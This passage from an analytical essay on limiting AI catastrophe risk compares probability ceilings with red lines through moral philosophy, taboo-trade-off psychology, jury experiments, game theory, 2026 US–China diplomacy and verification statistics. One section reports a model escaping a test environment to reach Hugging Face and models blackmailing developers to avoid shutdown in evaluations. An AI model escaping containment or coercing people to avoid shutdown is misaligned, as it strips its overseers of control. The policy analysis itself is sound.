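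These judgements about the cases are convincing, but there is no number of trips at which the series becomes wrong. Tenenbaum also has to say which series count as acts in their own right. Firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one revolver with four bullets, because the total risk is about the same. But setting up a court system is, in his view, an essentially different act from conducting a trial. The theory provides no way to tell in advance which of these a new case resembles.

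### Fair exchanges of risk

Some philosophers treat imposing a risk as a moral problem in its own right, rather than as a small amount of some other wrong. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from road traffic because they travel by car or receive goods by road.

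Hansson's test needs no threshold. It can rule out a tiny risk to villagers who live downstream from a factory and get nothing from it, and permit a larger one that everybody shares and benefits from. But it replaces the question of how much risk is too much with the question of what makes an exchange fair. It is also hard to apply to people who would rather stay out of the exchange, such as a pedestrian who would gladly give up cars.

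Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they usually compare people's objections one by one. They disagree about whether to judge an objection by a person's prospects before the act (the *ex ante* view) or by what eventually happens to someone (the *ex post* view).

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) illustrates the difference between judging by prospects and judging by outcomes with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick defends choosing the second because it gives every child better prospects. Judging by outcomes favors the first, because the children who die from the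 second could have lived with a limp, which is a smaller loss than death.

The *ex post* view could forbid much of ordinary life. Building a large bridge will probably kill a worker, and no commuter's shorter journey matters as much as a life. The difficulty with the *ex ante* view is that the right choice can depend on whether anyone knows who will die. If doctors learned from a list which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, those children would have a decisive objection, and choosing that vaccine would become wrong. The doctors would therefore have a reason not to look at the list, even though the number of deaths is the same either way.

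Judging an act by people's prospects can also override a prohibition completely. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case in which nobody knows who is on a bridge, so pushing that person off would lower everyone's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Everyone involved would want the push, but it still kills a person, and deontologists disagree about whether that is permissible.

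### A rule for many agents

Absolute prohibitions normally tell each agent not to commit the wrong, not to minimise how often it happens. *Duty and Doubt* says, "you must attend to your own wrongdoing first and foremost." When agents know for certain whether an act would break the rule, this works for any number of them, because nobody commits the wrong if everyone obeys. But when they are uncertain, everyone can stay within the permitted risk and somebody will still do what the rule forbids.

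Tarsney uses a chain of cases to show that a prohibition on killing innocent people can stop being absolute once it permits small risks of doing so. Suppose one agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then 1,000 agents in different places may each do the same, although the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is about 99.996%. If they may, it seems that one agent may do it 1,000 times over a lifetime, then all at the same time, then by pressing a single button, and then as a single choice. Next, suppose the risks are linked so that it is certain that exactly ten of the 1,000 targets are innocent. Finally, suppose the agent knows the names of those ten. The agent may now knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and the prohibition is no longer absolute.

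The theories stop at different points in this chain. Huemer can accept the conclusion, because the expected number of deaths was always ten. An absolutist who limits the total risk from all agents has to stop at the second step, which makes what one agent may do depend on what strangers have already done. Giving each agent a lifetime risk allowance blocks the third step, but lets 1,000 people do together what one may not do alone. Tarsney would stop where 1,000 choices become one. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's limit on the risk to each person blocks the chain only when somebody learns the victims' names, as does the *ex ante* view, while an *ex post* contractualist already has to consider the victims who are almost certain to exist when 1,000 agents act. Tenenbaum would ask a different question about whoever makes the rule, since adopting a policy for 1,000 people is a different act from following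 it once.

Tarsney's chain assumes that each agent endangers different people. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents each run an independent one in 10,000 risk of releasing a disease that kills everyone. Each agent is far below a 5% limit on the risk to any individual, but every person alive faces a total risk of about 9.5%. Every agent endangers everyone, so the risks are no longer easier to justify on the grounds that they fall on different people. Someone who judges risk person by person must either limit the risk each agent imposes, which allows the 9.5%, or limit the total risk each person bears, which makes whether one agent may act depend on what the other 999 do.

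## The political cost of stating an acceptable chance of extinction

A government that signs a probability ceiling has to tell its citizens what chance of human extinction it is willing to allow. Some will think the number is too high, and others will object to the government weighing the matter at all. Psychologists call this kind of weighing a taboo trade-off. It sets something people hold sacred, such as human life, against something ordinary, such as money or convenience.

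### Why weighing a life against money offends people

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the offence to a clash between kinds of relationship. Families share without keeping accounts, while buyers and sellers compare prices. Someone who asks their mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner applies the rules of buying and selling to a family meal. Fiske and Tetlock expect the strongest reactions when a person puts a market price on something that belongs to relationships of sharing and care, such as a child or a kidney. In their phrase, "to compare is to destroy". A parent who seriously considers an offer for a child has already failed as a parent, even if they turn it down.

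The 1997 article is mostly theory, with some pilot data. In 2000, Tetlock and four colleagues published experiments that tested the theory. In one, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated at length, even when he saved the boy. In another version, he had to choose which of two dying boys to save, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred values, and participants thought better of him if he took his time. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues add that participants responded to proposals to trade sacred values for money with "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own values.

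The outrage depends partly on how someone describes the choice. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. The administrator could say, for example, that the $1 million would save other patients. Bartels (2008) found a similar effect of context. Participants' approval of a harmful decision depended on which moral rules they endorsed when they judged it by itself, but on the total harm when they judged both options side by side.

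Officials cannot avoid these trade-offs, because they never have enough money to save everyone. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials avoid blame by obscuring the choice, delaying it or passing it to someone else. Committees that allocate organs, for instance, sometimes take a patient's social status into account but cannot admit it publicly. Fiske and Tetlock think explaining such a trade-off openly is probably the least effective political strategy.

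### Companies that calculated the value of safety

American car makers learned in court that weighing deaths and injuries against costs can anger jurors. Ford decided against an $11 safety change to its Pinto after a cost-benefit analysis, although it expected that the change could prevent almost 200 deaths by burning. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. A GM analyst had put the benefit of preventing such fires at no more than $2.40 per car. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

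GM's analysis in the Malibu case was bad, so the verdict does not show that jurors punish careful analysis. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, calculates that with a realistic value for a life, the benefit of moving the fuel tank would have been about $77 per car, enough to justify the move under GM's own method.

The economist Viscusi had tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment for *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), with 489 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per car. It did not make the change, people died, and a court awarded the families $800,000 in compensation. Each group read a different account of how the company had decided, then said whether it should also pay punitive damages and how much. Viscusi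 later tested two more accounts on another 206 people.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
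| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third company valued each life at $3 million, the figure the US road safety regulator used at the time. Ten lives therefore came to $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the change, so the regulator's method would not have required it. Participants still punished this company most heavily.

Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the company's figure and wanted the penalty to exceed the value it had put on a life, so a higher value led to a higher penalty. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* he also blames hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the results but doubts that hindsight bias explains them, because every group knew about the accident. He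 thinks the results may instead reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

The difference matters for a probability ceiling. A dollar figure can act as an anchor that raises a dollar penalty, but it is hard to see how "one in 100 million" would do so. If people object to the calculation itself, they would object to a government's calculation as well as a car maker's.

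### Challenges to the jury research

Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises a large body of jury experiments, some of them by Viscusi. Exxon paid for much of this research and cited it while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar objects that many of the experiments gave people a short summary with little of the defence's case, and that some left out jury deliberation. Punitive damages are also rare. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 awards a year in Florida from 1989 to 1998, and only around 7% of them concerned defective products.

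So the 85% in Viscusi's experiment is a poor guide to how often real juries punish companies. MacCoun thought the data "clearly too modest" to justify taking punitive damages away from juries, as Viscusi had proposed. The comparison between groups is more useful, since the accounts they were given differed mainly in what analysis the company had done. But the effect could be quite different in size after a full trial, with expert witnesses explaining why the company's method was reasonable.

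The last row of the table gives some support for that. A short explanation brought the median award back to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis, but 76% of participants still wanted to punish the company that gave the explanation.

### Signing a number for extinction

If a head of government signed Stuart Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year, an opponent could say that the government had agreed to 80 expected deaths a year so that technology companies could grow, which is a clear example of a taboo trade-off. The opponent could add that extinction would kill every voter's children.

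The government would be in a better position than Ford in some ways. It would be limiting a risk that others create, and nobody would have died yet. Viscusi's mock jurors knew that a particular design had killed people and that a fix existed. Voters would be judging a tiny probability in advance, and many might not care about it until something went wrong.

Even a ceiling of one in a billion would probably not remove the objection, because an opponent could still ask why the government did not insist on zero. Viscusi describes studies in which consumers would pay far more to reduce a product's risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than they would for larger reductions that left some risk. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he found that judges were less prone than jurors to this demand for zero risk. Officials who work with probabilities every day may also be less prone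 to it, and so underestimate how strongly the public will object to a number above zero.

Pointing to the size of the benefits may not help either. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) reports brain-imaging evidence that people process sacred values as rules rather than as costs and benefits. This is weak evidence about how anyone will vote, but it fits the finding that participants disliked the hospital administrator for deliberating even when he made the right choice.

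Tetlock's results suggest presenting the ceiling as a tragic choice. If advanced AI could cure diseases, a government could say it was weighing lives against lives. This would be honest only if the cures depended on accepting the risk. If safer, slower development would produce the same cures ten years later, the choice would be between the people who would die in those ten years and a small chance of losing everyone. That is still a tragic choice, but a government would mislead voters by describing it as "cures or no cures".

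### What a red line leaves unsaid

A red line avoids most of this trouble. Iliev and colleagues describe "protected values", a concept closely related to sacred values, as rules about actions that resist trade-offs, particularly with economic values. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without approval has the same form. A minister can say "we will never allow this" without stating how much risk is acceptable, so opponents have no number to attack.

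Whoever decides how good the approval test must be then makes the trade-off. In the earlier example, a test that caught 95% of dangerous systems left a 20% chance that at least one of 40 approved systems would cross the line. A minister who leaves that decision to technical staff is doing what Fiske and Tetlock call passing the buck, perhaps without realising it. Voters who have not been told about the 20% cannot ask for 2% instead, and an auditor cannot find that the regulator exceeded a tolerance it never stated.

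A red line may even give a regulator a reason not to calculate the risk. If a system crossed the line and a journalist then found a memo estimating a 20% chance that it would, the regulator would be in much the same position as Ford. In Viscusi's follow-up experiment, a company that ignored its own engineer's analysis faced a higher median award than one that had no analysis.

General Motors may have stopped analysing the costs and risks of safety decisions because juries had punished it for doing so. In 2014 it began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which had caused 13 documented deaths. Viscusi found no sign in the company's 315-page internal report that anyone had studied the costs and risks of the switch. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and investigators described meetings where managers nodded in agreement that something should be done, knowing that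 nobody would do it. Viscusi infers the link to jury verdicts from the timing and the company's culture, and GM could have had other reasons for keeping quiet, such as to avoid paying for recalls. Its silence did not make the cars safer, and it left less evidence for anyone who wanted to challenge the company's decisions.

Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies whose safety analyses follow the government's method and use its value for a life. Plaintiffs could not use such an analysis against a company unless it had rejected a safety measure that was justified under that method. A treaty based on red lines could borrow this idea by requiring regulators to estimate how many dangerous systems their tests miss, and protecting those who report the figure honestly. But this would make the tolerated risk public, creating the political problem that the red line had avoided.

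### Regulators who publish their numbers

Some governments already publish limits on the risk they will tolerate from nuclear reactors, rocket launches and aircraft, and Britain does the same for industrial risk. The agencies that set these limits still operate. The US Department of Transportation also publishes the value it places on preventing one death, which was $9.1 million in 2015, when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

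The department's explanation makes this price sound less offensive. It starts from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 workers accepts $910 for a one in 10,000 chance of dying that year, the group receives $9.1 million and can expect one death. The number describes what people accept for small risks to themselves, not the price of a particular person, so it is closer to a routine trade-off than a taboo one.

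Regulators also leave these figures out of their slogans. Viscusi notes that agencies generally promise to make food, drugs and cars "safe". It would be more accurate to say that they hope to keep deaths from food-related illness below 3,000 a year. Specialists can find and debate the number, but most voters never hear of it.

This is fairly strong evidence that a published tolerance need not ruin a government, but it is weaker evidence about a tolerance for extinction. A limit on reactor accidents can sit in a technical document for decades, while a treaty that named an acceptable chance of human extinction would be front-page news the day it was signed. A reactor limit also applies to an accident that most people would survive.

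### How the public reacted in 2026

People in the AI industry have stated much larger probabilities in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger supported him, repeated his own estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

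Axios describes the result as an online panic. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or an attempt to market the company through fear. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. The numbers were not new, but millions of people outside the industry were now listening. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who was still running Anthropic, had given Axios his 25% estimate a year earlier.

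Their alarm does not show what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Axios is surely right that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but the ceilings under discussion are far lower. Hubinger was also making a forecast, not proposing a limit. Someone can be horrified that a researcher expects a 10% chance of extinction and still support a law that allows a chance of one in 100 million.

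The episode also suggests that a government gains less than it might think by staying silent. Seven months earlier, Russell had accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone alive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). A government that has set no limit can face that charge whenever a researcher publishes a frightening estimate.

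Whether voters would accept a ceiling may depend on what they compare it with. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers said they would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When interviewers proposed a product that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it at any discount. The rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, that is about 14 times what shoppers would pay for a reduction.

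Someone who believes that AI poses no risk of extinction will see a ceiling of one in 100 million as permission to create a risk, while someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year will see it as a roughly millionfold reduction. Bartels' results suggest that a government should present the ceiling alongside the current risk. But it would then have to admit how dangerous it thought AI already was and explain how it intended to reduce the risk.

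## Which kind of limit states can agree on

A government that can defend a limit at home still needs its rivals to accept the same text. No court or majority vote can impose a treaty on a state that refuses it, so each party has to choose terms it expects the others to accept and keep.

### Why "none" is easier to settle on than a number

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can settle on the same answer without a rule for which is best. He asked people in Connecticut where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

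Focal points also matter when rivals can talk. A negotiator who retreats to an arbitrary position invites the other side to push for a little more, because nothing marks that position as the last one. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the main powers in Europe had in large quantities during the Second World War but did not use on the battlefield there. The two sides could keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom.

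"No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" has the same advantage. A probability ceiling has competing focal points. When Schelling asked people to name any sum of money that others would also name, almost all of them picked a power of ten. Proposed ceilings for AI also tend to be powers of ten, but there are many to choose from. A government that dislikes one in 100 million can propose one in ten million, which is just as round, and that tenfold difference could decide whether a company may release its next model.

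Only clear prohibitions have this advantage, and many red lines are unclear. For example, nobody has defined what it means for an AI system to "unduly" increase its power, so negotiators of a ban on such systems would have to bargain over the definition much as they would over a number.

### What a number brings into the open

Vague wording can help rival states sign an agreement. Two governments might both promise to keep weapons under "human control" even though one means that a person approves every strike and the other means that an officer can switch the system off. Each can honestly tell its parliament that it got what it wanted. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. It only postpones the argument until one government does something that the other thought was forbidden.

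A probability ceiling makes agreement harder because governments can disagree about both the tolerable risk and the actual risk. Suppose two governments accept Stuart Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year for extinction. The first thinks the current risk is one in a billion, a tenth of the ceiling, so it concludes that AI companies may operate. The second thinks the risk is one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the ceiling, so it concludes that they may not.

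This could make a ceiling easier to sign. The first government expects it to change nothing, the second expects it to halt frontier AI, and both may be content as long as the text does not specify who estimates the risk. The ceiling is then as ambiguous as "human control". But it cannot operate until somebody appoints the assessors, and both governments would know that the choice of assessors decides whether the ceiling halts frontier AI.

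States agree to numerical limits when they trust the measurement. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. There is also an international precedent for limiting a probability. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, uses a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight-hours for collisions caused by loss of vertical separation in airspace where airliners cruise only 1,000 feet above one another. Assessors can calculate that risk from records of how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights. They have no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and this is a bigger obstacle to a probability ceiling than any general reluctance to agree to numerical limits.

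### An experiment with uncertain danger

Parties have to want to keep a rule as well as agree on it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they could break their pledges.

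Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups in each:

| Version | Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Loss per player |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 |
| Uncertain loss | 150 | Between €10 and €20 |
| Uncertain threshold | Between 100 and 200 | €15 |
| Both uncertain | Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 |

Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players still proposed group targets, but pledged less than their share and then gave less than they had pledged.

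The difference comes from the payoffs. With a known threshold of 150, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the other nine to contribute their shares can save at most €6 by holding back and would lose €15, so it is in that player's interest to keep the agreement.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary return of €0.05. A chip that costs €1 therefore returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, so each player would rather leave the purchase to someone else.

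In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that groups often cooperated again once it was small enough. With the payoffs above, the turning point is a range just under 16 chips wide. In a range narrower than that, buying one expensive chip reduces the buyer's own expected loss by at least the chip's price.

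For AI, the threshold would be the point at which a capability leads to catastrophe, and nobody knows where that is. With a red line, governments know exactly where the rule is, which solves Schelling's problem, but they still don't know where the danger starts. A government whose developer goes slightly over the line can still hope that nothing will happen, like a player who withholds one chip. The students could agree on a clear target, but they still lost when the threshold was uncertain.

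If every party expected the others to abandon restraint after the first violation, the red line itself could create a sharp threshold. Crossing it would have large and predictable consequences, regardless of where the real danger lay. This effect depends on how credible the threat to abandon restraint is.

A ceiling is closer to the game with an uncertain threshold, because it treats danger as a chance that rises gradually. Raising the risk from 1 in 100 million to 1.1 in 100 million adds almost nothing to a government's own expected losses, but the extra freedom may be worth billions to its companies. Better risk estimates would help with both kinds of limit, though the 2014 experiment suggests that modest improvements might change little until the uncertainty became quite small.

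The experiments also suggest that governments need not agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Even if one expects a million deaths and another expects extinction, both may cooperate to avoid the danger if they know where it lies.

The players were students playing for small sums, and frontier AI differs from the game in two ways that have opposite effects on cooperation. First, ten equal players shared the €2 benefit of each chip, while two countries lead in AI. If only two players shared that benefit, each would get back the full €1 cost of a chip and have no temptation to free-ride. Second, no player in the game could use another's restraint to pull ahead, but a country that slows its AI developers may lose military and commercial ground to its main rival. This probably makes agreement harder than the experiments suggest.

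### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The firmest limit in the diplomatic record predates the Global Call. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only that decision and does not define human control or provide for inspection.

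The next agreements came from meetings between Xi and Donald Trump in 2026. They discussed AI regulation in May, and officials then planned the two countries' first dialogue on the subject under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to establish that dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

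An incident channel forbids nothing, but it may reduce the chance that one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even an incident channel needs a threshold, since somebody must decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

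The September texts also contain a small example of rivals describing one agreement differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, refers only to "AI" and mentions no agreement on terminology.

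The differences in November were more important, because they concerned which military decisions need a human. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

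The first rule covers every military decision, including whether a drone fires at a single vehicle, while the others cover only major actions, which Bessent did not define. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control.

The official Chinese accounts do not mention the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese-language account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention military decisions either. These accounts are summaries, so the omission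 does not mean that China rejects Bessent's version, but it leaves readers without two official texts to compare, which they had in 2024. More than a week later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

| Date | What the leaders supported | Public source | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
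| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Leaving that decision to AI |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | A US official | Launching a major operation without a human |

### Washington's objection to new institutions

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So he was willing to accept narrow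 arrangements with China while opposing global rules.

The American position mainly concerns who could make such rules. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House plan to press the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new bodies for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, but governments often cite its agreed language when they make their own rules.

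This objection applies more strongly to a probability ceiling than to a red line. Two leaders can promise, without any verification, not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A ceiling means very little until a common assessor estimates the risk, and Washington opposes that kind of institution. The two countries could start less formally. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and shared methods would be a step towards estimates that both could trust.

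### The requests from the United Nations

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for much more on September 7, 2026, when he urged the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chain to agree on international red lines. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

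A limit based on those examples would restrict companies now. Stanciuc connects the first example with the July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, and notes that blackmail has appeared in published evaluations of models from several laboratories. A government that adopted Türk's standard as a red line would have to decide at once what to do about existing systems. That is probably one reason the governments of the countries where the leading companies are based have not adopted it.

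António Guterres has put more emphasis on managing risk. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he called for an AI risk management framework within a year and for independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

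A ceiling would need much of this, though none of it is a ceiling itself. Other industries learned to estimate the chance of rare accidents by using shared tests and records of near misses. Guterres reserved categorical language for uses of force. Xinhua reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone, and that he repeated a call to start negotiations on a binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons. His term ends on December 31, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

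The Global Call's deadline falls on the same day. As of December 5, 2026, governments had not agreed on red lines, and they do not appear to have even launched negotiations, the campaign's more modest step. The last obvious opportunity is the G20 leaders' summit on December 14 and 15 (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Trump and Xi are due to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, but an agreement on the scale of the Global Call is very unlikely because the host opposes new institutions.

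### No government has put forward a ceiling

No government appears to have proposed a maximum probability of AI catastrophe. The nations that promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul came closest, but they do not appear to have published a number since.

Every limit that the United States and China have endorsed is categorical, as Schelling's theory predicts, but this does not establish that states prefer prohibitions. Two statements are a small sample, and nobody has offered a ceiling in negotiations, so none has been rejected. Officials may have avoided numbers because of the taboo on trading lives for profit, because they distrust the estimates, or because the best-known campaign asked for red lines. The record is better evidence about which prohibitions states will accept than about how they would respond to a ceiling.

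### Whether agreeable lines are weak lines

Governments may instead be able to agree on these red lines because the lines constrain them so little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments comply with most of their treaties, which some scholars took as a sign that treaties work well without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that many treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would do without it.

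By that standard, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is shallow. A leader who lets software decide whether to start a nuclear war gives up the most important power of the office, and there is no sign that Biden or Xi wanted to. Bessent nearly made the critics' argument himself when he defended the Shenzhen understanding. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead over China.

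The contrast with autonomous weapons supports the objection. The two powers agreed to forbid something neither of them wanted, but agreement has stalled on AI targeting, which armies already use. Guterres told the Security Council that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and after years of discussion he was still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty. Armies that use AI to choose targets would have to give something up if a treaty restricted it.

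Even a shallow promise can be useful. Each side may fear that the other will automate its nuclear forces to react faster, and may feel pressure to do the same. If both publicly promise not to, a general who proposes automation has to argue against stated policy. The promise helps more if states make it before the technology becomes tempting, because it is easier to give up an option that nobody has built a programme around. The benefit is hard to measure, and without verification a government could secretly break its promise.

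One counterexample is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a categorical limit that required substantial sacrifices. It took effect in 1997 and bans an entire class of weapons, and its members have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared stocks under international inspection. But the talks took more than a decade, and the major powers had come to see chemical weapons as having limited military value. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines prohibited a weapon that large armies still wanted, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Governments can agree to demanding prohibitions, but they accept them most readily when the thing they give up has lost much of its value to them, whereas frontier AI is gaining value every month.

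The objection therefore weakens the case for red lines without helping ceilings much. A ceiling of one in 100 million would be very deep if independent assessors applied it, since few developers could show that their risk was below it, but shallow if each government made its own estimate. The drafters who turn the Shenzhen understanding into a text will face the same choice. To make it binding, they would have to define "major" and "involved", and each government would then learn which military decisions the other intends to leave to machines.

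## Which kind of limit can be verified

If the United States and China made the Shenzhen understanding binding, each would want to know whether the other was complying. An inspector would have to establish whether a person had taken part in every decision to launch a major operation. That question has a definite answer, but the evidence is in command records that no army wants to show a rival.

Under a probability ceiling, an inspector would have to decide whether the estimate a developer submitted, say one in 200 million a year, was sound, because there would be no event to look for.

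### What an inspector has to establish

| Limit | The inspector's question | Evidence of a breach | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use, such as AI launch authority | Did a government do this? | Orders, software or a witness | Full access to the command system |
| Ban on an action, such as self-copying | Did a system do this? | One unapproved copy | Complete records of where the system ran |
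| Ban on an ability | Could a system do this? | One successful test | Many failed attempts, never conclusive |
| Probability ceiling | Is the estimate sound? | A better estimate above the limit | A good argument, never conclusive |

The main obstacle to verifying bans on uses and actions is access. If the ban is on an ability, an inspector could have full access and still be unsure whether a model has it. A model that copies itself once in a test clearly can do so, but one that fails a thousand times might still be able to, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools or instructions.

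Vague wording makes any of these questions harder to answer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests drawing one boundary around clearly acceptable behaviour and another around clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. That could help inspectors judge more consistently whether a red line has been crossed. It would do little for a probability ceiling, because the limit is already precise and the doubt is about the risk estimate.

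### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a regulator runs n trials of a system and it never fails. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

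| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

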